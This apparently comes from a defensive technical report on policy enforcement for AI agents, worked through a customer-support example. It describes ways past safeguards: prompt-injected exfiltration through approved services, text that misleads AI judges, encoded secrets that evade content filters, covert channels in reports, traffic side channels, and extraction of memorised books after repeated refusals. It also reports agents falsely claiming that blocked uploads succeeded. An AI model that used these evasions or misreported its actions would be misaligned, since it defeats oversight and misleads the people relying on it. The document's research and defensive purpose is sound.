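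A monitor that checks only a single run's actions cannot always detect that an assistant is disclosing information about a customer. Suppose the assistant emails Ms Okafor that her refund will take five days. One version of the assistant tells every customer this. A second version writes "five days" if another customer, Mr Lind, has an open dispute, and "three days" if he does not. Only the second version's email reveals whether Mr Lind has a dispute, to anyone who knows how that version behaves. But if he does have one, both versions send the same email to the same address, so the monitor has identical evidence and must make the same decision in both cases.

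The company could run the assistant twice, once with Mr Lind's dispute in the records and once without, and compare the emails. If both runs use the same random choices, any difference reveals a leak. Matching emails rule out a leak only in the cases the company tried.

The layer can instead enforce the limit suggested earlier, under which the assistant reads only the record of the customer whose case is open. Unlike noninterference, that rule is a safety property. But it also prevents legitimate uses of Mr Lind's record, such as noticing that he and Ms Okafor have reported the same fault. A less drastic rule uses labels to let the assistant read the confidential record but block any outgoing message built from it. This blocks some harmless emails too, because the label shows where a text came from and not whether it reveals anything. It can also miss a leak. A model that has read the record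 could choose between two ready-made public messages based on what it read, and the rule would allow either one because both are correctly labelled public. How much information escapes in practice from systems whose access rules work correctly has to be measured, and the section on data the model reads discusses this.

### Rules that need a judgement of content

Some rules are safety properties but depend on a fact that no program can establish reliably. Ray gives the example "never email personal data to a recipient who is not on the approved list". The layer can check the recipient against the list, and it can find card numbers fairly well because they have a fixed format. But "the customer who moved to Leeds after her divorce" may identify someone without containing a name or number, and recognising that takes a judgement about meaning. A classifier or a second language model can make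 that judgement, but it will make errors. Its miss rate is the share of violations it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of permitted actions it stops.

Most such checks produce a score and block everything above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false blocks. Each miss rate has a lowest false-block rate that any rule could achieve with the information available, and these pairs of rates form the error frontier. A 1933 result by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson gives the best rule, which is to block an item when the evidence would be sufficiently more probable if the item were a violation than if it were permitted.

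An invented example shows why the frontier is a hard limit. Suppose a check can detect only whether an email contains a person's name, and names appear in 90% of violations and 20% of permitted emails. Blocking every email with a name gives a miss rate of 10% and a false-block rate of 20%. To halve the misses, the check must also block half of the emails without names, which it can only pick at random. This lowers the miss rate to 5% but raises the false-block rate to 60%. Adding a second check that detects only names doesn't improve this tradeoff.

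Ray proves more generally that no rule, combination of rules or wrapper using the same information can get below the frontier. Real classifiers usually make imperfect use of the text they read, so a better classifier, or two whose mistakes differ, can still improve on a poor one. To get below the frontier, the check needs new information. It might help to know where a passage came from or whose record the assistant has just opened. A later section considers signals from inside the model. More information never worsens the frontier, but it doesn't always improve it.

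Supplying the source of an instruction is worthwhile only if the judge can use that information. Ray tested how well models do this with pairs of identical tool calls that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted text from a tool. A model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 96.7% of pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in 56.1%, and one with half a billion did no better than chance.

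Even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose the layer examines 1,000,000 calls, 100 of which are violations, and that it misses 5% of violations and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate calls. It would block 95 violations and 9,999 legitimate calls.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Permitted calls | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
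| All calls | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than 1% of the blocked calls are real violations. Reviewing each blocked call for one minute would take an employee about 168 hours, and someone who sees a hundred false alarms for every real violation will probably start approving calls without much thought. The company can reduce false alarms by first applying an exact rule to select which calls to check. If all 100 violations are among 20,000 emails that leave the company, checking only those emails with the same error rates would still catch 95 violations and block only 199 permitted emails.

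Small miss rates also add up. If an attacker gets 20 attempts and each has an independent 5% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64%.

Ray's measurements suggest that real judges can be much worse than the 5% and 1% in this example. The main test gave 23 AI judges 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security. For one judge, Gemma-2-9B, a threshold chosen to keep misses below 10% produced a false-block rate of 78%. When the target was 5%, the procedure set every judge to block everything, but only because the sample was too small. The method needs at least 19 malicious examples to certify a 5% miss rate, and only half of the 35 were used to set the threshold. The instructions were also short and lacked the context of a real task, so these figures may be too pessimistic for a check that has more context.

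The same judges did worse against text written to mislead them. For eight of the 11, a short addition to the text they read raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points without changing the underlying request. A miss rate measured on ordinary traffic can therefore understate the rate under attack.

Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems that behave identically without a gate and have judges with equal error rates. After a block, one system stops and the other proposes a new violation. No test that runs without the gate can distinguish them, so the company has to test its assistant with the gate on.

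When Ray did this over 949 runs per setting, attacks succeeded in 4.7% of runs without a gate. A gate based on the 3-billion-parameter model cut this to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A gate based on the 7-billion-parameter model blocked only 12% of calls and barely affected completed tasks, but attack success fell only to 3.2%, a drop that could be due to chance. In a separate comparison of 389 tasks, the stricter gate stopped 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, while five attacks succeeded only with the gate. Ray takes these five as proof that blocking changed the agent's behaviour, but some may reflect ordinary variation between runs if the agent's output was partly random.

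### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The error frontier depends on how much information a check has. Computing time can be a separate limit, because the evidence may be in the text but take too long to extract. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to prove five results about filters outside a model.

| Filter | What can exist | Assumption |
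|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter that runs much faster than the model | A model, and harmful prompts for it that the filter can't distinguish from innocent ones | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Any efficient prompt filter | The same, if the model shares a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions exist |
| Any efficient prompt filter | The same, if the model has a public key that the attacker uses | Public-key encryption exists |
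| Efficient output filter, even one that runs longer than the model | A model whose harmful outputs look the same to the filter as another model's harmless ones | Time-lock puzzles exist |
| Filter that rewrites prompts using a permitted set of edits | A model that still produces harmful outputs after the rewriting | A hidden watermark can survive those edits |

A time-lock puzzle is quick to create but takes a set amount of computing time to solve, even with many machines working in parallel. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Cryptographers widely accept that such puzzles and functions exist, although nobody has proved it. The results on prompt filters also require that innocent prompts be varied.

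Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model's architecture and weights cannot achieve safety, and that an aligned system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgement. This conclusion is broader than their theorems. Each prompt theorem proves that some model defeats the filters, and they concede that this model may behave in contrived ways. The output theorem proves only that filters fail for some combination of model and standard of harm. The theorems don't show that the support company's model behaves this way, or how often an ordinary filter misses an ordinary harmful request.

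Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. They cite a 2016 attack on programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain. The attackers stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw once regarded as a theoretical curiosity. That is a good reason not to promise that a filter will catch every harmful prompt for any model, particularly one from a supplier the company doesn't trust. It isn't evidence of how common models with such weaknesses are. The theorems also don't establish that a check with access to the weights would succeed.

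The argument for assuming a weak filter is that anyone with a filter as capable as the model could use that filter instead of the model. This is persuasive for a filter that must recognise every kind of harm, but it doesn't apply to a program that compares an email address with a list. Such a program is far weaker than the model, but it can be right every time because the comparison doesn't require understanding the message.

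*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) identifies which rules a guard can enforce perfectly on a model that could produce any finite text. A guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one if and only if some program can always decide whether a text is forbidden. A list of banned phrases meets this condition, but "never output a false statement of arithmetic" and "never output a program that would perform a harmful action when run" do not. For any rule that fails the condition, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes.

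A guard can make infinitely many mistakes and still make them rarely. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum on the average error. They show that for any pattern of use, some guard blocks every forbidden output and almost never blocks a permitted one. However, no general method can construct that guard. They also note that an exact filter may exist but be too slow to use, a problem that Ball and colleagues study.

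Controlling actions avoids part of the problem. No program can always tell from another program's text whether running it will delete a customer's record, but a monitor that sees every deletion request and can stop it doesn't have to predict anything. Amer and colleagues prove that such a monitor can be exact for any named set of actions. But if the harm lies in the text an action delivers, as with an email that reveals a dispute, the monitor has to judge the text, and the original problem returns.

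An allowlist of tools is much less useful if one of the tools can run arbitrary code. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that an agent can then run a dangerous program using only approved tools, because the program reaches the interpreter as data. Any guardrail will miss some programs that behave like a given dangerous one or block some that don't. Strict limits on time and memory make it possible in principle to tell these programs apart, but the general problem is still too hard to solve in practice, and the limits also change which programs count as dangerous. The support assistant has no interpreter, and the company should not give it one. A coding assistant needs one, so its rules have to cover what the code does to files and network connections.

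The two papers disagree about whether their results apply to people. Franco and Gershenson treat a chatbot that leads someone to commit a crime as mathematically the same case, and call it impossible to verify. Amer and colleagues limit their corresponding theorem to a recipient who carries out every encoded program exactly, with unlimited time and memory, and they say it is not a theorem about persuasion. The narrower claim seems right, since no human reader fits that description.

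Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, look at what happens when a filter gets more computing time. They start from the view that safety training usually makes harmful outputs less likely without making them impossible. They then argue that a filter limited to a fixed number of queries to the model must let some harm through. In their tests, a filter asked a model for several answers to a hostile prompt and chose the one with the lowest risk score. These are the shares of chosen answers that counted as harmful with the simplest of the filters:

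| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70 billion) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues interpret this as a floor above zero. The first 16 queries helped much more than the next 48, but all three rates were still falling at the end, and the largest model's fell by a quarter in the last step. One of their theoretical bounds also shrinks towards zero as the number of queries grows. They used a keyword rule, with no human check, to decide which answers were harmful, and they say their figures are not definitive lower bounds.

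The argument also holds only if the filter must return one of the model's answers. An enforcement layer can refuse instead, and one that refused every request would let no harm through. The floor for the support company therefore depends on how many legitimate requests it is willing to block.

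## Disclosure of data the model reads while working

The support assistant has to read customer records to write about them, so anything in a record it opens can end up in what it sends. Suppose the secret is that a customer, Mr Lind, is disputing a £140 refund. The table lists four ways this fact could leak and what a check on the outgoing text can do about each.

| Route | Example | What a check on the text can do |
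|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | An email to Ms Okafor contains a sentence from Mr Lind's record | Find it reliably, if the check can compare the email with the record |
| Rewording or encoding | The email mentions "a neighbour of yours who wants his £140 back", or contains the record in another character format | Find some cases, depending on the classifier and on which formats the check can decode |
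| Inference from permitted facts | The email contains several harmless details that together identify Mr Lind | Usually nothing, because each detail is permitted |
| Counts, errors, length and timing | A report gives the number of disputes on Mr Lind's street as one | Read the count or error message, but not work out what it reveals without knowing the question; it has no access to timing |

Keeping a value out of the model's context avoids much of the difficulty of recognising it in the model's output. The model may still have learned the value in training, which the next section covers.

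### Removing data before the model reads it

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, tested this approach under the name out-of-band policy enforcement. They work at Redpanda Data, which has a production version of the system, and they evaluated a simplified prototype that they released. The prototype is a proxy between an agent's tools and the databases behind them. It handles a read as follows:

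1. The platform attaches the agent's identity to the call, where the model can't change it, and the proxy uses that identity to select a policy.
2. A connector translates the call into an operation, a type of record and a set of fields that the policy can refer to.
3. The policy permits the call, denies it, or holds it for a decision by someone outside the agent.
4. If the call is permitted, the proxy narrows the query, for instance to one project and at most 100 records, and sends it to the database.
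5. The proxy drops any returned records that the agent may not have, removes forbidden fields, and masks sensitive patterns such as passwords in the remaining text.
6. It cleans the information around the data, such as error details, and passes the result to the agent.

The data owner writes a policy that limits what any agent can receive. A second policy, for a particular agent, can only tighten that limit. A developer working on the support assistant therefore couldn't restore a field that the data owner had removed.

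The test used synthetic records in mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two common systems for tracking work and support requests. Millstone and colleagues ran 71 tasks under 17 combinations of model and safeguards, three times each, for 3,621 trials. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. In the primary comparison, every agent had six data-handling rules in its prompt, and half of the trials also used the proxy. A trial failed if protected data entered the context, if an exact protected value appeared in the final answer, or if a forbidden change to the database succeeded. An AI judge decided whether the agent had completed the task.

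| Outcome | Rules in the prompt | Same rules plus the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three failures | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data entered the context | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the final answer | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change went through | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Task fulfilled | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work fulfilled without a failure or disclosure | 22.0% | 58.9% |

Most of the drop from 57.6% to 0.2% comes from data that entered the context, much of which never reached the final answer. Without the proxy, the final answer contained an exact protected value in 3.7% of trials. That figure is low largely because of the prompt rules, since agents without them disclosed an exact value in 27.5% of trials. But the rules barely changed how often protected data entered the context, and data there can still leave through a later tool call.

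The raw percentages also give some scenarios too much weight. The 71 tasks belong to 35 scenarios; the largest scenario has 12 tasks, and 23 scenarios have only one. Millstone and colleagues therefore compared the same tasks with and without the proxy and gave each scenario equal weight. The proxy cut failures by 41.2 percentage points on this measure, with a 95% confidence interval of 27.7 to 54.9. This estimate is better because variants of one scenario are not independent tests. A fault in how the mock databases handled queries affected 116 trials in this comparison, but excluding them changes the estimate only to 40.5 points.

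The proxy also reduced failures when an AI attacker could rephrase its request after each reply. On the 20 tasks with such an attacker, 74.9% of completed runs failed without the proxy and 0.9% failed with it. The attacker didn't know the policy and didn't probe the connectors for faults.

The loss of completed work is harder to interpret, partly because the policy was meant to stop some of that work. Twelve of the 71 tasks asked for an operation that the policy denied or held, and agents behind the proxy fulfilled none of them. They fulfilled about 73% of the other 59. Only five tasks should have passed through the proxy unchanged, too few to estimate how often it would interfere with ordinary work.

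Another test, on Claude Sonnet 4.6, added the protections in stages. With only the limits on calls and whole records, 46.7% of trials had no failure. Removing fields from the permitted records raised this to 69.4%. Masking whole fields and restricting which fields the agent could write raised it to 88.6%, and masking patterns inside free text raised it to 100%. Meanwhile, the share of tasks fulfilled fell from 75.1% to 66.2%.

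The last stage is the least dependable outside the benchmark, because a pattern matches only text its author anticipated. Removing a whole field avoids this problem. If the support company removes the date-of-birth field, the assistant receives no date of birth from it, however staff typed it. The notes field is harder to protect, because staff can write anything there and the assistant needs most of what they write.

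Field removal also depends on knowing what a tool returns. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which only 234 of 1,856 tools on popular open-source servers declared the structure of their output. For the rest, someone has to write the description and update it whenever the tool changes. Filtering can also mislead the agent. If the proxy removes Mr Lind's report, the assistant might tell Ms Okafor that nobody else has reported her fault. A warning that some records are hidden would prevent this error, but it could reveal that such a report exists.

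Millstone and colleagues compared the proxy with a more familiar control, in which a second model reviews each message the agent writes. They left the tools unprotected and had Claude Haiku 4.5 pass or replace each message from a Sonnet agent. The failure rate was 58.6% with the reviewer and 0.0% with the proxy. The reviewer read each message only after the data had entered the context and any forbidden change had gone through. Both count as failures, so the result mainly reflects when the reviewer acts and is weak evidence of how well it recognises a bad answer. The reviewer also needed 930 extra model calls, and it sometimes replaced useful answers, so agents fulfilled 58.7% of tasks with it and 66.2% with the proxy. A final review could still stop the support assistant from showing an employee the wrong record, but it can't recall an email that a tool has already sent.

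### What can be worked out from permitted data

In four of the 1,065 trials with the full proxy, the final answer contained an exact protected email address that had never entered the context. The agent had combined a person's name with the organisation's usual address format, in some cases while explaining why it would not disclose the address. The proxy still met its guarantee that the removed value would be absent from the response it filtered, but that guarantee is much weaker than noninterference.

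A check on the final answer could have caught these four addresses if it had a list of the real ones. But someone who saw the check block one guess and allow several others could conclude that the blocked guess was correct. When a value is this easy to guess, the company would do better to make sure that knowing it doesn't give anyone access to anything.

In the second failure, the proxy masked email addresses in the results, but the database still applied the agent's search conditions to the real addresses. The agent searched on the masked field and reported how many rows matched, which revealed parts of the addresses. One AI judge classed this as disclosure, while the other classed it as revealing only that protected data of a certain kind existed. The automatic test recorded no failure because no protected value appeared in full.

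The direct remedy is to refuse any search condition that the agent places on a field it may not read. The proxy has to track whether each condition came from the policy or from the agent, because the policy itself may need a condition on a hidden field, such as "return only records that belong to this team". The agent loses some useful searches. The support assistant, for example, could no longer find a customer by a phone number it isn't allowed to see.

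Counts can reveal a secret even when the agent searches only on fields it may read. Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz described this problem for statistical databases in 1979. One common defence is to withhold any count below a minimum, such as ten. Suppose the assistant learns that 41 customers in Leeds have open disputes, and that 40 of them live outside Mr Lind's street. Both counts exceed the minimum, but the difference reveals that exactly one customer on his street has an open dispute.

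Rounding both counts to the nearest ten gives 40 and 40, which hides the difference. It would not hide the difference between 45 and 44, because they round to 50 and 40. A query budget also limits how many questions someone can ask about the same data. This needs a counter like the one for daily refunds, covering every account and session that one person could use. Five employees with separate budgets can still pool their answers. A tight budget also obstructs honest work, since a report on 30 regions may need 30 counts.

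Millstone and colleagues name minimum group sizes, coarser counts and query budgets as possible defences, but they tested none of them, so a company that relies on one would have to measure its effect on its own data. The support company has an easier option because its assistant does not need to count customers. The company can compute the weekly totals with ordinary reporting software and give the assistant no tool that returns them.

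Error messages need similar care. An agent behind the prototype's proxy gets the same failure message for every denied call, with no policy name or reason, which limits what it can learn from denials. But agents in Zheng and colleagues' tests complied far more often when a denial came with an explanation. The company can explain denials without disclosing data if the explanation depends only on the request. "You may open only the current case" reveals nothing about Mr Lind, provided the assistant gets the same message when it requests records for people who aren't customers.

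### Approving an address does not approve the message

A list of approved destinations doesn't stop an agent from sending secrets to a service on the list. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) of Suprep AI Labs tested this with a coding agent that had to upload a status report to an approved service. In some runs, hostile text in the project files told the agent to include a secret in the upload. The secrets were synthetic, and the researchers recorded what arrived at the receiving server, so their results don't depend on the controls' own logs.

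They ran two sets of tests, with 110 and 300 runs. A run counted as harmful if the secret reached a server, the agent contacted an unapproved server, or a protected file changed. The table shows harmful runs among those with an attack, and completed tasks among those without one.

| Controls | Harmful, first set | Harmful, second set | Completed, first set | Completed, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
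| None | 7 of 14 | 12 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Check on proposed tool calls | 2 of 14 | 6 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| Isolation without network access | 0 of 14 | 0 of 36 | 6 of 8 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with approved requests sent from outside the isolated environment | 2 of 14 | 4 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |
| The same, plus a search for lines from secret files | 0 of 14 | 2 of 36 | 8 of 8 | 24 of 24 |

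Isolation prevented every observed harm but also blocked every legitimate upload. To restore the uploads, Singh and Srinivasa added a mediator, a program outside the isolated environment that sends a request on the agent's behalf once the tool-call check has approved it. All the legitimate uploads then succeeded, but so did some uploads that contained a secret. The check had access to the full message, but its rule covered only the destination.

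The last row adds a content check that blocked any message containing a complete line from a file known to hold secrets. This stopped both remaining disclosures in the first set, but in the second set it missed a message that contained only part of such a line. In a separate test of 72 runs, encoded copies also got through. Singh and Srinivasa's own detector missed three of these encoded disclosures, which they found only when they decoded the messages later. A company that measures its filter's miss rate with a similar detector could also miss disclosures and overestimate how well the filter works.

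These tests were small, with one locally run model, attacks written by hand and two repeats of each task. Both misses in the second set came from the same task. With a one-sided 95% bound, a result of 0 in 14 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%, and 0 in 36 with a rate of up to 8%. The tests show that the gap can occur, but not how often the support company could expect it in its own assistant.

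Singh and Srinivasa found the same problem with less basic software. They combined SafeAgents, which scans proposed calls and can refer them to an AI judge, with OpenShell, which isolates the agent. When a mediator sent the approved requests, the encoded secret arrived in both runs of one attack. The scanner had found nothing suspicious in those calls, so it never referred them to the judge. In 12 of the 80 runs, the judge received a call but gave no readable verdict. The system blocked those calls, as it should when a check fails. When Singh and Srinivasa replayed the cases, the judge reached its 256-token limit before finishing its answer. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, it returned a verdict every time.

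They also tried a rule based on the agent's history. Once the agent had tried to read a listed secret file, the rule blocked all the agent's later web requests and shell commands. None of the six attack runs under this rule was harmful, but the rule also blocked legitimate uploads and the encoding of a public file. The section on hidden instructions covers a more precise method that labels data and tracks the labels through a program.

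### Fixed output formats

A content filter has to recognise a secret to block it, so it may miss one in an unfamiliar encoding. An output contract blocks that secret because it allows only the messages on its list.

Singh and Srinivasa's first contract allowed four exact messages to one address. It blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads. Their content was right, but the agent had written a line break as two visible characters instead of the actual line break the contract required. After each of the four refusals, the agent claimed that the upload had succeeded. The support company would therefore need to check with the receiving service whether an upload succeeded, rather than rely on the assistant's reply.

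A revised contract accepted several ways of writing the line break, decoded the content and compared it with the approved text. In four new runs, both legitimate uploads arrived and neither attack did. The first contract's losses therefore came from formatting. But Singh and Srinivasa designed the revised contract after seeing those losses. It also allows only a short status line, alone or followed by one fixed public text, whereas a useful weekly report has to vary.

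Any message that can vary can carry some secret information. If a contract allows *N* different messages, each one can carry at most log₂ *N* bits. Suppose the weekly report lists 20 cases in a fixed order and gives each one of four statuses. The 4²⁰ possible reports allow each report to carry 40 bits, which is enough for a twelve-digit account number. The model would have to report false statuses to send the number this way, and a person reading the report might not notice. Even a one-sentence free-text comment could carry far more.

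The company can close most of this gap by having ordinary software fill in the statuses from the database. The assistant then chooses only which cases to include, and a fixed rule such as "every case opened this week" removes that choice too. The same method works for the email about Ms Okafor's refund, where software can insert the amount and the date into a template. It works badly for a complaint that needs an individually written reply, so the company has to go back to limiting what the assistant reads in those cases.

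### Message length and timing

Some information leaves without appearing in any message. A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and many services send each token as soon as it is ready. This is known as streaming. Encryption hides the words but not their length, because the encrypted data is as long as the original plus a constant:

size(encrypted) = size(original) + *C*

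Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or another user of the same Wi-Fi network, can therefore see a series of sizes and pauses. An enforcement layer that checks text won't block the answer, because the employee who receives it is allowed to read it.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) of Microsoft measured how much these patterns reveal. They sent 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to identify the money-laundering conversations by packet size and timing. They scored the classifiers with a measure that combines precision, the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall, the share of conversations about the topic that are flagged. A perfect classifier scores 100%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored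 above 97%.

McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the topic. For 17 models, the projected precision was 100% at a recall of 20%, which would let an observer identify some of these users with almost no false alarms. That projection is fragile, as they partly acknowledge. If they tested on a fifth of the unrelated questions, or about 2,343, a single false alarm would correspond to 4.27 false alarms for each real case. At a recall of 50%, precision would then be

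0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) ≈ 10.5%

which is exactly the figure they give for four of the models. One wrongly flagged conversation can thus separate an alarming result from a fairly weak one. The general finding that topics leak is much firmer than the claim of perfect precision.

They tested three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was vulnerable and responded poorly to the defences.

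| Defence | Score before | Score after | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random text of varying length to each piece of the answer | 97.5% | 92.9% | More data to send |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | The answer appears in larger steps |
| Insert dummy packets | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

Sending five or more tokens at a time worked much better for most of the other models tested. But some services that already grouped tokens, including Alibaba's, remained vulnerable.

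McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had introduced fixes by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft's Azure service by October. Other providers declined, and several had not responded by November. OpenAI's fix adds a field of random text to each piece of a streamed answer, and Azure adopted the same method. Microsoft's blog post *Whisper Leak* (2025) says Azure's fix reduces the attack to a level the company no longer considers a practical risk.

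The projections give that conclusion some support, although a score of 92.9% after the fix may seem too high for it and Microsoft is judging its own product. One model without the fix had a similar score of 93.4%, and its projected precision was only 2.3% at a recall of 10%, so an observer would have had about 42 false alarms for each correct one. But the attack improved as McDonald and Bar Or collected more data, so a fix that is adequate now may not be adequate later.

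Agents expose more information to an observer, because each task produces its own series of model calls. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 2,838 runs in which several agents worked together on tasks such as bargaining, coding or contract analysis. Using only the encrypted traffic, a classifier picked the right one of ten categories in up to 90.7% of cases. In 60,000 ordinary exchanges with ten models, it identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and which of six types of question was asked with 76.7% accuracy. The conditions favoured the observer, because Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models on their own machines, the classifier only had to choose from categories it had been trained on, and the 60,000 exchanges used just 60 different questions.

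Side channels can reveal confidential data as well as topics. Schneier on Security's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes a study in which an attacker could extract more than 25 tokens per second from a confidential data store used to speed up the model's predictions. The proposed defences were again padding and sending tokens in groups.

The strongest form of padding sends packets of equal size at a constant rate, whatever the model is doing. It hides most of the pattern but wastes capacity and slows the answer. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) summarises the overhead of less demanding schemes for web browsing. One added about 31% to the data sent and 34% to the delay. Another added 18% to the data, but the attacker still identified the right website 48.3% of the time. Streams from language models have a different structure, so these figures are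 only a rough guide.

Most of this is the provider's responsibility, but the support company can turn streaming off. Employees don't need to watch an email draft appear word by word, and the check on the final reply needs the complete text anyway. They would wait longer before seeing anything. An observer could still measure each answer's total length, the time it took and the number of calls the assistant made. If those matter, the company can route the traffic through a shared encrypted connection that mixes it with other traffic, or run the model on its own network.

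## Disclosure of data held in the weights

Limiting what the assistant reads does not change what its model has already learned. Suppose the support company fine-tuned the model on tickets that include Mr Lind's complaint about his £140 refund. The ticket database stores that complaint as a record and checks who is asking before returning it. Fine-tuning adjusts the model's weights slightly after each small batch of tickets. The complaint's effect is spread over a very large number of weights and mixed with the effects of every other ticket and of the provider's original training. No part of the weights corresponds to Mr Lind's record, so the company has nothing to attach a permission to, and every employee who uses the assistant uses all of its weights.

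The model can also disclose a memorised passage without a tool call, by writing it in an ordinary reply. A harness like Agentao passes such replies to the user without a policy decision. Data labels don't help either, because they follow text from tool to tool, and text from the weights has no label. Deleting the ticket from the company's database doesn't remove it from the weights.

### What one output shows, and what takes many

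*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) uses "memorisation" for the encoding of specific training data in a model's weights. Training-data extraction means getting the model to reproduce such data, word for word or nearly so. Membership inference means deciding whether a particular record was in the training set. Model extraction means copying a model's behaviour by collecting its answers and training another model on them.

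| | What one output can show | What appears only across many outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | A long passage that matches a ticket is strong evidence of it; an ordinary answer proves nothing | The share of the tickets that the model has memorised |
| Training-data extraction | The passage itself | How much of a long document someone has collected, and how many refusals came first |
| Membership inference | Almost nothing, since the answer need not contain any ticket text | Whether the model treats one record differently from similar records outside the training set |
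| Model extraction | A normal answer to a normal question | High volume, a narrow range of tasks, and accounts that act together |

Membership matters when the training set is sensitive. If the company had fine-tuned a model only on tickets from customers in debt, anyone who learned that Mr Lind's ticket was among them would know he was in debt, even if the model never repeated any of it. The usual evidence of membership is the probability the model assigns to a text, which tends to be higher for text from its training set. Common phrases also get high probabilities, so a score means little without scores for comparable texts. OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a non-profit security organisation, recommends obscuring a model's confidence scores because many attacks rely on detailed output. The support company's employees don't need these scores, so withholding them wouldn't affect their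 work.

Even output that matches the training data may not have been memorised. In Millstone and colleagues' tests, agents worked out email addresses they had never received. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Luo and colleagues that cues in the prompt can inflate estimates of memorisation. A ten-word match with a ticket could easily be a stock phrase, but a whole matching paragraph almost certainly came from training.

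### How much text production models reproduce

Ahmed and colleagues tested four commercial models in August and September 2025, with the providers' safeguards in place. They tried to recover books, mostly ones that an open model was already known to have memorised, and measured the share of each book that came back in long, nearly exact passages. These are the results of one run per model for the first Harry Potter novel:

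| Model | Share of the book recovered | Attempts needed to get past refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank them by risk. The novel was also an extreme case, since most experiments on the study's 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. But Ahmed and colleagues recovered at least 94% of two copyrighted books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In December 2025, three months after they told the providers, their procedure still worked on some of the systems. The providers have since released newer models, from which the procedure might recover more or less. The results do show that a model can refuse to recite a text and still have nearly all of it in its weights.

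A model is less likely to memorise a support ticket than a famous novel, which probably occurs many times in a large collection of web text. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* summarises earlier studies, which found that memorisation increases with model size and with repetition in the training data. But one of those studies recovered hundreds of exact passages, some rare and sensitive, using only queries. Fine-tuning also often goes through a small dataset several times, so even a ticket that appears once in the database may be repeated in training. The company should test its own model with tickets it knows were in the training set.

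The last column of the table matters for monitoring. No single refused request would have looked serious, but 258 consecutive refusals from one account should draw someone's attention long before the first success.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training a small model on a larger one's answers. Developers do this routinely, and it is legitimate when the larger model's owner agrees. Lawfare treats distillation attacks and model extraction as the same thing, and cites Google's report of a case involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published much larger counts in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) and its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026).

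| Companies to which Anthropic attributes the campaign | Period | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together | Reported in February 2026 | Over 16 million, through about 24,000 accounts |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

Anthropic counted these exchanges and attributed them itself, and it competes with the companies it names. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, supports the general account. The increase since February may partly reflect better detection.

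A typical prompt in these campaigns could be a plain request for careful data analysis. Anthropic recognised the campaigns because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands of variations on the same request. An enforcement layer that checks each exchange separately would therefore allow nearly all of them, and each decision would be correct on its own.

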